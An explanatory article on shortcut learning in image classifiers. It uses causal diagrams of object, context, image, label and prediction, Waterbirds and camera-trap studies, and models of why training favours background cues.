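# Causal diagrams of object, context and predicted label, and how fixing the context tests an image classifier

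## Shortcuts, causal diagrams and interventions

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird", usually with a score for each class. To build one, developers collect images, attach the correct class to each as a label, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Most current classifiers are neural networks, with millions of these numbers. The most widely used version of ImageNet, a set of photographs from the web, has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

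Training reduces the average loss, where the loss measures how far the classifier's output is from the label. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studies how this average can be low even when the classifier repeatedly gets one small, unusual group of pictures wrong.

Developers test a classifier on images that were not used in training to find out how well it works. They usually split one collection of images at random, train on one part and test on the other. Statisticians call such test data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A classifier that had only memorised its training images would fail this test. But any regularity in the collection, even an accidental one, will appear in both parts.

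Mucsányi and colleagues separate the "what" of a task (which class goes with which image) from the "how" (which cues in the image the prediction rests on). In a picture of a car, the body of the car is one cue and the highway behind it is another. Images and labels alone specify only the "what", so if cars nearly always appear with highways, the data do not rule out the highway as a cue.

### Shortcuts

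Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land (*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, 2025). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A rule that used only the background would therefore label 95% of each class in the training set correctly. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, whereas a random split of the training collection would have kept roughly the same imbalance.

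A classifier that labels images by their background is using a shortcut, a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the association it relies on changes. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defined shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions. *Mind the Tail*, an October 2026 paper on choosing training data, still uses Waterbirds as a controlled case and calls the fault a "background shortcut".

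Before the term "shortcut learning" came into use, machine learning researchers had written about the same idea as "dataset bias", and animal psychologists had long known it as "unintended cue learning". Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that found their way through a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle colours, which rats can hardly see. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and they could no longer find their way once the experimenters controlled for odour.

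Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a toy problem in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve the problem with at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three rules work equally well on i.i.d. test images, so you can't tell from a good score on those images which rule a network has learned. The simple network they trained had learned to use position.

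The images alone don't determine that position is the shortcut and shape is the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended rule depends on the observer, and Mucsányi and colleagues likewise hold that people, rather than data, define tasks. Someone has to decide that a bird's label should depend on the bird, and the discussion below takes that decision as given.

Real image collections contain shortcuts for ordinary reasons. Cows graze on grass, so most photographs of cows also show grass, and a thousand more photographs of cows would mostly show it too. Geirhos and colleagues therefore doubt that larger datasets solve the problem, and say that even very large ones usually contain many shortcuts.

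Two years before the term existed, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured how much more often a classifier errs at new locations. The study used images from camera traps, which biologists fix in one place in the wild and which are triggered by heat or motion. Each camera therefore photographs the same patch of ground repeatedly. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They trained a network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those ten and on images from nine locations not used in training. With empty frames excluded, the network misclassified 19.06% of images from the familiar locations and 41.04% from the new ones.

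It is hard to say how much of that gap is due to the background. Beery and colleagues stayed within one region, which kept the species much the same, and the overall mix of classes in the two test sets was similar. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, so moving to a new location still more than doubled the errors. Using four times as many training images per location raised accuracy on cropped animals at the new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. But lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between locations, and a rectangular crop keeps some of the ground in view. The study is good evidence that classifiers of that time failed in new surroundings, but weaker evidence about the background in particular.

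Later work has extended the comparison to more regions without separating the possible causes. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) described catastrophic drops in accuracy in new geographic regions and attributed them to both changed backgrounds and species missing from the training data. In January 2026, *WildIng* paired the 2018 images with pictures from the Serengeti, again to study the effect of changing regions.

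### Causal diagrams

To separate the background from everything that changes along with it, we need a way to write down what influences what. A causal diagram does this with variables joined by arrows. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as how high a flame burns or what lies behind a bird. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. "Directly" is relative to the variables in the diagram, since someone could always add an intermediate step. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point.

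In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009), a computer scientist who developed much of the method, warns readers to pay attention to missing arrows. He explains that an arrow means only that one variable may influence another, with the strength of that influence still to be estimated from data. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption because it sets the influence to zero.

Five variables are enough for a classifier:

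- O is the object, the thing in the image that the label is meant to name.
- C is the context, whatever else is in the image and is not meant to decide the label. It may be a background, a second object, or a metal token that one hospital's staff place in their X-ray frames.
- X is the image itself, the pixels.
- Y is the label, the class given in the dataset.
- Ŷ, read "Y-hat", is the prediction, the class or score that the trained classifier outputs.

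The bird and the background both affect the pixels, which gives O → X and C → X. The classifier receives only the pixels, which gives X → Ŷ. Any influence of the context on the prediction therefore runs along C → X → Ŷ. Whether changing C changes Ŷ depends on what the classifier computes from the pixels, and here the graph its developers intend may differ from the one training has produced. The place of Y in the graph, and any link between O and C, depend on how people built the dataset.

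Behind each diagram stands a set of structural equations, one for every variable that has causes in the drawing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether anyone has put meat on the grill. Each equation has one effect on the left and its causes on the right. For the classifier, the two equations that matter here are

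X = f(O, C, U) and Ŷ = h(X),

where f stands for the way a scene turns into pixels, h for the trained classifier, and U for everything the diagram omits, such as noise in the camera's sensor.

These equations have a causal direction that school algebra ignores. In algebra, we can rearrange "symptom = disease plus other factors" so that the disease is alone on the left, as though symptoms caused it. The geneticist Sewall Wright added arrows to his equations in the 1920s to rule out that reading. Pearl adds another condition: each equation describes a separate mechanism, which stays the same when someone changes another one, just as replacing an igniter doesn't change how the gas knob works.

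A diagram also shows which variables can be associated, meaning that knowing the value of one gives information about the value of the other. Two variables can be associated through a path that follows arrows in either direction. Whether they are depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along the path.

In a chain such as knob → gas level → flame, the knob's position gives information about the flame, but it adds nothing once the gas level is known. Knowing the middle variable therefore blocks the path.

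In a causal diagram, a common cause has arrows to two effects. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman's bouts of potassium deficiency make her likely to eat bananas and to get migraines. Bananas and migraines are then correlated although neither causes the other, and the correlation disappears among days on which her potassium level is the same. In camera-trap images, the common cause is the camera's location. It determines the background and affects which animals walk past, so background and species are correlated.

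A common effect, where two arrows point into the same variable, works the opposite way. The path between its two causes is closed until someone learns the value of the common effect or of something it influences. For example, when two coins are tossed, the result of one gives no information about the other. But once a truthful witness reports that at least one landed tails, the results become linked, because if the first is heads, the second must be tails. The image X is a common effect of the object O and the context C (O → X ← C).

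Pearl called the full rule d-separation. A set of known variables blocks a path if the set includes a chain variable or common cause on that path, or if the path contains a common effect and the set includes neither that effect nor anything downstream of it. If the known variables block every path between two other variables, those two are independent given the known variables. An open path usually makes the two variables associated, though the effects of two open paths can cancel exactly.

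The rule has an important limitation for classifiers, which is that different diagrams can imply the same associations. A chain, the same chain reversed, and a common cause in the middle all imply that the two outer variables are associated, but become independent once the middle one is known. No amount of passively collected data can distinguish these three without further assumptions. Pearl makes the more general point that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

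### Setting a variable from outside

Intervening on a variable, rather than only observing it, means setting its value by a process outside the diagram, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Every other mechanism stays the same. Pearl writes do(C = c) for setting the context to the value c. The intervention replaces the equation for C with the constant c. In the diagram, it removes all arrows into C and keeps all arrows out of C. An intervention on several variables removes the arrows into each of them, as in Hitchcock's (2018) definition in *Supplement to Causal Models*.

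If someone poured kerosene into the grill and lit it, the flame's height would no longer depend on the knob. The meat would still respond to the flame, because the arrow from flame to meat is intact, but the gas level would not. If a passer-by sees a low flame, that is evidence that someone turned the knob down, but if the passer-by set the flame with kerosene, its height is no evidence about the knob. Similarly, the woman having eaten a banana is a bad sign for her afternoon, but handing her one does her no harm. Randomised drug trials depend on this difference. Researchers assign the drug by coin flip, so that education and health insurance, which would ordinarily affect who gets it, no longer do.

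In the bird dataset, a water background gives information about the bird because the dataset pairs the two. If someone takes a picture of a bird and puts water behind it, the bird stays the same and the background reflects only that person's choice. This intervention cuts every path that leads backwards from C to its causes, so if the prediction differs from the one for the same bird on land, the difference came through C → X → Ŷ. P(Ŷ | C = c) is the distribution of predictions among images that happen to have context c, and P(Ŷ | do(C = c)) is the distribution after someone has given every image that context. The two can differ no matter how many images there are.

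The condition that every other mechanism goes on as before is demanding, and the camera-trap comparison doesn't meet it. A new location changes the background, the light, the animals and their poses, and often the type of camera, so the rise in errors from 19.06% to 41.04% combines the effects of all these changes. An intervention on the background alone would put the same coyote, in the same pose and light, in front of a different hillside.

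## How object, context and label are related in the data

To put the same coyote in front of a different hillside, researchers must first specify which parts of the picture are the coyote. They also need some idea of why coyotes and hillsides appear together, because the reason affects whether the pairing will hold in new pictures.

### Where the object ends

Many image collections come with bounding boxes, which are rectangles that someone has drawn around each object. The simplest rule treats whatever is inside the box as object and whatever is outside as context. In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) applied this rule to features, meaning properties of a scene, such as the presence of a wheel, that a neural network has learned to detect. They counted a feature as part of the object if it responds mostly inside the box and as context if it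 responds mostly outside. A car's wheels are therefore part of the object, and the asphalt is part of the context. The rule is easy to apply but crude, since a box around a cow also includes the grass between its legs.

Context is often a second object that could have had its own label. In the same photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a monitor, the monitor is context when the task is to detect keyboards, and the roles swap when the task is to detect monitors.

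Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context*, looked for pairs like this in datasets where each image has several labels. For a category b and a possible context z, they calculated

bias(b, z) = (average score for b in images showing both b and z) ÷ (average score for b in images showing b without z).

A ratio well above 1 means that the classifier is less sure of b when z is missing. The measure is directional, so a high value for skis given people does not indicate whether the value for people given skis is also high. In COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs, 2,209 images show skis with a person and only 29 show skis without one.

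A person on a skateboard is a harder case because, as Singh and colleagues noticed, most pictures of someone riding are taken from similar angles, while pictures of the board alone vary more. A lower score for the lone board may therefore come from the angle as well as the missing rider, and the ratio can't separate the two. The rider also hides part of the board. When Singh and colleagues trained a network to use separate regions of the image for the two categories, it sometimes got worse at recognising objects in their usual context. They suggest that the surrounding pixels hold useful information. They aimed to recognise skis alone without losing accuracy on skis with a skier.

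Some photographs of skin lesions show a coloured patch on the skin nearby. The patch is context, however close it is to the lesion, because it is not part of the disease. Reddened skin around the lesion is harder to categorise because a doctor might read it as a symptom.

Fur colour is part of the object, not its context. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, made two altered versions of a cats-and-dogs dataset, one with only dark cats and light dogs and the other with the reverse. A classifier trained on dark cats and light dogs correctly labelled 93.92% of test images with the same pairing but 45.78% of those with the reverse pairing, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. A classifier trained on the original images scored between 89% and 93% on all three test sets.

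In Penzel and Denzler's illustrated example, darkening the background behind a dog didn't change the predicted class for any of the three classifiers, but darkening the dog's fur changed it for both classifiers trained on altered data. A test that changed only the background would have missed this effect. Penzel and Denzler could vary fur colour on its own because their method describes an image as a collection of properties instead of regions. An analyst who is worried about fur colour has to name it as a property to test, because it isn't part of the background.

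The analyst therefore chooses C, and has to state that choice before running any test. Otherwise, whenever a cue turns out to matter, the analyst can decide that it was part of the object, and every classifier will pass. The data don't determine this choice, as the toy problem with stars and moons showed. Several cues coincide perfectly in that problem, and Mucsányi and colleagues call such a dataset a "diagonal dataset".

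### How objects and contexts become associated

Once the analyst has stated C, there are several possible reasons why it goes together with O. One is a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Technicians put a metal token on the patient, in the corner of the frame, and its position varies slightly from hospital to hospital. The network had learned to detect the token. This helps if the token's position gives away the hospital and pneumonia is more common among one hospital's patients than another's:

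pneumonia ← hospital → position of the token

An association can also come from selection, even when object and context are unrelated in the world. Suppose there are 400 photographs, with 100 each of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A collector keeps 90 of every 100 pictures that look typical and 10 of every 100 that look odd. The dataset then has 90 cows on grass and 10 on sand, and the reverse for camels, so the ground predicts the animal 90% of the time. The diagram is

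animal → kept in the dataset ← ground

Whether an image is kept is a common effect of the animal and the ground. Every image in the dataset was kept, so the animal and the ground are linked in the data, just as the witness's report linked the two coins.

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of selection. A dataset for predicting biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions contains only patients who reached a dermatology clinic. Access to healthcare differs between racial groups, so the disease can look more common in one group than it really is. Skin colour around the lesion then helps to predict the biopsy result, although nothing about the lesion itself has changed.

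Sometimes the context brings the object about. Lopez-Paz and colleagues imagine a picture of a car on a bridge over a river. If someone removed the car, the bridge and the river could stay as they were. If someone removed the bridge, the car would have nothing to stand on. In this sense the bridge is a cause, though not the only one, of the car's presence:

bridge → car

Lopez-Paz and colleagues extend the idea from one scene to whole categories by counting the images in which removing A would make B disappear and those in which removing B would make A disappear. A causes the presence of B if the first count is sufficiently larger than the second. They give asphalt as a cause of cars in this sense.

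The object can also produce its context, as a car produces its shadow:

car → shadow

Waterbirds has this form too, although by human design, since its makers picked a background to go with each kind of bird.

Context can also be associated with the label when the object is equally common in every context. Jones and colleagues describe cases in which the disease looks different from group to group. For example, if one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another, its scans show the disease at a later stage. In other cases, the labels differ because doctors diagnose one group by stricter criteria than another. Jones and colleagues split the image into features that the disease produces and features that reveal the group. If the disease is equally common, looks the same and is diagnosed by the same criteria in every group, the group features add no information about the label once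 the disease features are known, so the best possible classifier has no reason to use them.

Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, tried to measure how strong such associations are in ImageNet. They used an image generator to make pictures with known changes of viewpoint and background, and trained a network to estimate those changes from the pictures. They then ran the network on real photographs and tried to predict each photograph's class from these estimates alone. The predictions were up to eight times better than chance. Mao and colleagues call this a lower bound, because their generator captures only some kinds of variation. However, the network's input is the whole photograph, so its estimates could also include some information about the object, which would raise the figure.

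Finding out where an association came from is much harder, because different diagrams can imply the same associations. Jones and colleagues built pairs of medical examples with this problem, in which one association is legitimate and the other isn't. Lopez-Paz and colleagues are more optimistic, but they need an extra assumption, roughly that a cause and the mechanism producing its effect carry no information about each other. For example, suppose y is a straight-line function of x plus noise, where x and the noise are independent and each is spread evenly over a limited range. If we rewrite x as a function of y plus noise, the spread of the new noise changes with y, which reveals the direction of causation.

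"Discovering Causal Signals in Images" describes a network trained on artificial data to recognise statistical signs of which of two variables causes the other. When the researchers applied it to image features, those inside the bounding box tended to look like effects of the object's presence. They had expected this, since many of those features are parts of the object. They expected at most a weak pattern for context features, because a context may be a cause or an effect. The method is therefore little help in explaining why a particular object and background go together. To explain that, one has to find out how people collected the data.

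### What the label records

Researchers also disagree about whether the arrow between image and label should point to the label or to the image. Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what the label is. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest imagining that someone had digitally edited the image before the label existed. If the label could then have been different, the image is a cause of the label.

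For photographs of skin lesions, the direction of the arrow between X and Y depends on how the label was produced. If Y is the result of a biopsy, editing the photograph can't change it, because the laboratory examines tissue. The biopsy result stands in for the disease, which causes the lesion's appearance, so Castro and colleagues draw Y → X. If Y is a doctor's visual judgement of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", editing the photograph could change it, so the arrow is X → Y. Predicting a cause from its effect, as with the biopsy, is called anti-causal prediction, and predicting an effect from its cause is called causal prediction.

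Some labels depend on more than the image. A label taken from a radiologist's report seems to depend on the scan, but Castro and colleagues point out that the radiologist may also have seen blood tests, which could matter more than the scan.

Jones and colleagues make the distinction easier to draw by giving the patient's true condition and the recorded label separate variables. If the true class belongs to O and Y is only what the dataset records, the two cases are

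X ← O → Y for a biopsy result, and

O → X → Y for an annotator who looks at the picture.

When an annotator assigns the label, the context can also influence it, through C → X → Y. Someone who sees a blurred brown shape on grass may write "cow" partly because of the grass. Training a classifier on such labels encourages it to rely on the context too. Castro and colleagues similarly point out that a model trained on radiologists' hand-drawn tumour outlines on brain scans learns to reproduce their way of drawing rather than the true anatomy.

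In Waterbirds, each label came with the bird's original photograph, so pasting the bird onto a new background couldn't change the label.

### Published graphs compared

Most causal graphs for this problem have an arrow from the context to the image. They differ in how they connect the context to the label, and the label to the image. Papers also use different letters for the variables (Z is the background in one graph and the disease in another), so this comparison names the variables in words.

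*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) contains the graph that fits Waterbirds most closely. The label and the background both generate the image, but the label affects it only through the object's features. A dashed two-headed arrow between label and background means that they are associated but neither causes the other, so changing one would not change the distribution of the other. Makar and colleagues explain that such an association often comes from an unobserved third variable, such as the environment where people collected the data.

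*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) also uses a dashed line, which can stand for a common cause or for selection. Its examples are texts, but the same structure applies to images. In the anti-causal version, a reviewer's star rating for a film causes the words of the review, and the film's genre also affects them. In the causal version, the words of a product review cause readers to vote it helpful, and the unwanted influence is whether the review is positive or negative. Positive reviews might get more helpful votes because book buyers are both more cheerful and freer with their votes, which would be a common cause. A positive tone might also have a real effect on the votes, if enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more useful reviews.

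Mao and colleagues' 2020 graph includes the common cause as a hidden variable that causes both the background and the label. For example, a ladle often appears with a hand holding it. The researchers infer this variable from the association they measured in ImageNet, assuming that no common effect is involved. That assumption is questionable for photographs from the web, because people choose which pictures to take, post and keep, and this selection could produce the same association.

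The same graph has an arrow from the image to the label and none directly from the object to the label, because Mao and colleagues hold that the image contains everything needed to predict the label. This creates a path from background to image to label, but they say the background doesn't cause the label. They note that a path of arrows is necessary for an effect but doesn't guarantee one. This amounts to assuming that human annotators ignore the background, which one could check by changing the background and asking them again.

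Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) draw the arrow from image to label, reversing the more usual direction "on purpose", because people produce the labels by looking at the images. A hidden "concept", such as the flippers and wings of a waterbird, affects both the image and the label. The background affects only the image, and the association between waterbirds and water arises in the process that combines them into pictures.

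*Improving Weakly-supervised Object Localization via Causal Intervention* (Shao, Ye and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different task, finding where an object is in an image when the training data specify only which object is present. If ducks nearly always appear on water, the network can't determine where the duck ends. Shao, Ye and colleagues draw a graph in which context is a common cause of the image and the label, where "image" means the feature maps that the network computes, not the pixels. Context also affects the label through a second route, a representation that combines the features with typical contexts for each class. They argue that without this route, context could contribute nothing to the label once its influence on the features was cut.

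| Graph | Image and label | Context and label |
|---|---|---|
| Makar and colleagues | label → object's features → image | associated, neither causes the other |
| Veitch and colleagues, anti-causal | label → text | common cause or selection |
| Veitch and colleagues, causal | text → label | common cause or selection, and possibly an effect through the text |
| Mao and colleagues, 2020 | image → label | hidden common cause |
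| Mao and colleagues, 2022 | image → label, with a hidden concept behind both | linked through the making of the image |
| Shao and colleagues | image features → label | context → combined representation → label |

Shao and colleagues' method located birds correctly in 58.39% of images in one bird dataset, against 52.4% for a standard method. This supports the method but isn't much evidence for the arrows in their causal graph, since they also changed the design of the network. Their graph conflicts with Makar and colleagues' graph, in which changing the context does not change the label. Both graphs can be reasonable if "label" means the name an annotator gives the bird in the first and the bird's actual species in the second, since water in the background can influence what an annotator calls a distant bird but does not change its species.

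### Which associations should survive a change of setting

A causal graph also implies what will stay the same when the classifier moves to a new hospital, country or camera. Veitch and colleagues keep the causal relationships fixed and let the common cause or the selection rule change. For example, books may be rare in the training data and common later, or the training data may include only frequently reviewed films while later data includes all films. Veitch and colleagues also keep the overall share of each label constant, because a change in that share would affect the error rate even without a misleading association.

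For Makar and colleagues' graph, this can be written as a product. With O standing for the features of the object,

P(Y) · P(O | Y) · P(C | Y) · P(X | O, C)

is the joint distribution of all four variables, and only P(C | Y), how often each label comes with each context, may change. A waterbird looks the same as before, and the way bird and background combine into pixels is also the same.

Suppose half of all pictures show waterbirds and, as in the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water. A picture with a water background then shows a waterbird with probability 0.95. This probability falls to 0.5 if half of each kind of bird are on water, and to 0.05 if 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds are. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only the background falls by the same amounts, while a classifier that uses only the bird has the same error rate for any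 P(C | Y).

The prediction is different if the image causes the label and there is no hidden common cause. Then P(Y | X), the probability of each label for a given picture, describes how annotators label pictures. It should stay the same as long as the annotators work in the same way, even if far more cows appear on beaches. If the annotators relied on grass, P(Y | X) would still reflect that.

Mao and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under their graph, a hidden cause of both the image X and the label Y means that P(Y | X) can change from one setting to another. P(Y | do(X)), the distribution of labels when someone sets the image from outside, stays the same. They also proved that images and labels alone aren't enough to calculate P(Y | do(X)) without further assumptions.

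If the context causes the object or the object causes the context, the association between them may be durable. For example, cars in another country will still need something to drive on, and they will still cast shadows in sunlight. But an analyst may want a classifier that can also find a car on a lawn, so the classifier should not necessarily use a cue just because it is durable.

Statisticians usually call an association spurious if it is not causal, but such an association can still be stable. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon and neither affects the other, yet a model that predicted tides from moonlight might remain fairly accurate indefinitely.

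Jones and colleagues propose asking whether the link would still exist in an imagined, unbiased setting where people use the classifier. Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so they would let a model use signs of age in a brain scan, and they warn that forcing the model to ignore them would make its predictions worse. Unequal access to a skin clinic also links a patient's group to the diagnosis, but they wouldn't want a model to rely on that. They say that deciding which links a model should use takes knowledge of the application and ethical judgement.

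### Purely spurious associations

Veitch and colleagues define one case in which the context has nothing legitimate to contribute. Write X_∖C for the part of the image that the context doesn't influence. The association between label and context is purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | X_∖C, C,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the variables after the bar are known. In words, once we know the context and the part of the image that the context leaves untouched, the rest of the image gives no further information about the label.

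Waterbirds comes close to meeting this condition. The cut-out bird is the same whichever background is behind it. If we know the cut-out and whether the background is land or water, we learn nothing more about the bird from the exact pattern of the waves.

The condition can fail in ordinary photographs. Suppose that, on water, ducks swim with their legs hidden, while landbirds perch on posts with their legs showing. Whether the legs are visible then depends on both the bird and the background. Leg visibility also helps to identify the bird even when we know that the background is water, particularly if the beak is hard to see. A classifier that had to ignore everything the background affects would lose this information.

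The definition applies only after someone has chosen C. Veitch and colleagues leave each analyst to decide what to do about associations that fail the definition, based on whether the dependence is spurious for the analyst's purpose. In their film example, using the genre to predict the rating may or may not be reasonable.

Bell and Wang studied how researchers make this judgement in practice. In an initial sample of 65 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, they found very few that relied on causal theory or a formal causal definition. They identified four kinds of reason for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it won't generalise to new data, a person wouldn't use it, or it could cause harm. The metal token in the X-rays is objectionable on all four grounds. Grass behind a cow is less clear-cut. It may fail to generalise, but a person might still use it, because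 people also use surroundings to recognise an animal they can't see well.

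## The intended graph and the learned graph

Developers may want a classifier to ignore the grass behind a cow, but training may still produce one that uses the grass. In the intended causal graph, the prediction depends on the object and not on the context. The learned causal graph shows what the trained classifier's prediction actually depends on.

### When the context has an arrow to the prediction

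Drawn in full, both graphs contain the path C → X → Ŷ, because the background always fills some of the pixels and the network always receives them. The difference appears only when we leave out the image. Putting the equation for the image into the equation for the prediction gives

Ŷ = h(f(O, C, U)) = g(O, C, U),

where g goes straight from the scene to the prediction. The learned graph has an arrow C → Ŷ if there is at least one object o, one setting u of the omitted factors, and two contexts c and c′ for which

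g(o, c, u) ≠ g(o, c′, u).

If no such combination exists, there is no arrow from C to Ŷ, however many background pixels the network processes. For example, a network might use the background to find the bird's outline but not to choose the label. The intended graph has O → Ŷ and no arrow from C to Ŷ.

This definition is strict, since one changed prediction for one bird satisfies it. Whether an arrow exists also depends on whether Ŷ means the class or the score. In Penzel and Denzler's cats-and-dogs test, background changes that left the predicted class the same still moved the score of the classifier trained on the original images by an average of about 0.06 percentage points per step, a tiny but statistically significant amount. That classifier therefore has an arrow from background to score, though the test found none from background to class. An analyst needs to report how large an effect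 is as well as whether it exists.

Makar and colleagues write the intended classifier as a function of X*, the part of the image through which the label acts. For a bird, X* is its visible features. They assume that X* can be recovered completely from the image. If reeds hide the beak, this assumption fails, and even a classifier that uses only the bird will give different predictions with and without the reeds.

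The data graph, which shows how object, context, image and label come about in the dataset, is different again, because it describes pictures and not a classifier. Penzel and Denzler connect the two in one diagram. The labels affect which inputs end up in the training data, the training data determine the network's weights (its adjustable internal numbers), and the weights and the image together determine the prediction:

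labels → training data → weights → Ŷ ← image

After training, the weights are fixed. Changing a test picture's label would not change the prediction, and the association between birds and backgrounds in the dataset can affect the prediction only through the weights. Balancing the dataset would therefore not change the existing classifier's rule unless someone retrained it.

### Three classifiers for the same birds

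In an invented example, waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of images. This match could arise for any of the reasons that can link object and context. Classifier A uses only the bird, K uses only the background, and B uses both. The last three columns give the share of images of each kind that the classifier labels "waterbird".

| Picture | Share of ordinary images | A | B | K |
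|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | .98 | .98 | .98 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | .98 | .60 | .02 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | .02 | .40 | .98 |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | .02 | .02 | .02 |

B is right on 98% of matching pictures and 60% of mismatched ones, so its accuracy on ordinary test data is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.961.

The same calculation gives .98 for A and .932 for K. If each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, A still scores .98, but B falls to .79 and K to .50, which is no better than guessing.

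Ordinary accuracy hides the problem because mismatched images are rare. In a test set of 500 images, about 25 are mismatched, and B gets about ten of those wrong. A classifier that used only the bird could also be right 96.1% of the time, so the score alone can't distinguish it from B.

### When the bird is hard to see

There are two reasons why training can produce the extra arrow from context to prediction. One is that context can improve predictions when the object is unclear. Suppose a blurred bird looks four times as likely to be a landbird as a waterbird, and it is on water. In the example, water is 19 times as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds (95% against 5%). If we assume that, within each class of bird, the bird's appearance is independent of the background, we can multiply the two pieces of evidence. The odds of a waterbird are then

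1/4 × 19/1 = 19/4,

which is a probability of about 83%. On the training distribution, a classifier that ignored the water and answered "landbird" would be wrong on 83% of such pictures.

The independence assumption fails for the ducks whose legs are under water, so multiplying the two odds could count the same evidence twice.

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one with the lowest possible error for a given distribution. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* that standard training aims for this classifier. So when the object leaves some doubt about the label and the context is informative, training is supposed to find a classifier that uses the context.

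A classifier that uses the background stops being the best one when the association between background and label disappears. If half of each kind of bird are on water, the background contributes odds of 1 to 1, and the blurred bird is again probably a landbird. Makar and colleagues prove more generally that, in their graph, the Bayes-optimal classifier depends only on the object's features if label and context are independent.

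### When the bird is easy to see

The other reason is that the background is easier to learn than the bird. Networks often use it even when every bird is clear enough to identify and they could get every training image right without the background.

A small model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows how this can happen. The label y and the background a are each +1 or −1, and they agree with probability α. The classifier receives β_c·y from the object and β_s·a from the background, where the β values are the strengths of the two features, and it adds them up using one weight for each. Training is by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The shortcut wins if

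β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

If both weights start at zero, the two sides of this inequality are proportional to their first adjustments. The factor 2α − 1 appears because the background moves its weight in the right direction in a fraction α of the images and in the wrong direction in the rest. At a match rate of 95%, this factor is 0.9, so the background only has to be about 11% stronger than the object to get the larger first adjustment. When the researchers varied the strengths and the match rate, the learned behaviour changed where the two sides were equal.

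LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result for a two-layer network. Their inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends only on whether the first two entries differ, and neither entry alone helps predict it. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small fraction λ of the examples. They train the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each adjustment to the network's weights from a random batch of examples.

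Early in training, the network's responses to the true signal and to the shortcut both grow exponentially, but the response to the shortcut has a large head start. Soon the network classifies most examples confidently by the shortcut alone. Examples it already classifies correctly and confidently contribute almost nothing to the next adjustment, so most of the data no longer help it learn the true rule. In the theorem, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees. This happens with roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

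The theorem covers an extreme case, in which λ shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. The bird example has a fixed 5% of exceptions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. In a simulation with 100 entries and 10% exceptions, the true signal was still greatly suppressed. With a large enough share of exceptions, some of the network's units learned the true signal while others kept the shortcut, so the network depended on both cues, as B does.

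To compare the two reasons in experiments, researchers need to know how much use of context the data justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measure a model's reliance on a shortcut and subtract the Bayes-optimal classifier's reliance on it. They also distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it).

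In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave information about the class. When the circle was four times as large as the square, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle, even when the square's colour predicted the class better. Size might therefore help explain why networks use backgrounds, which often cover more of a picture than the object does.

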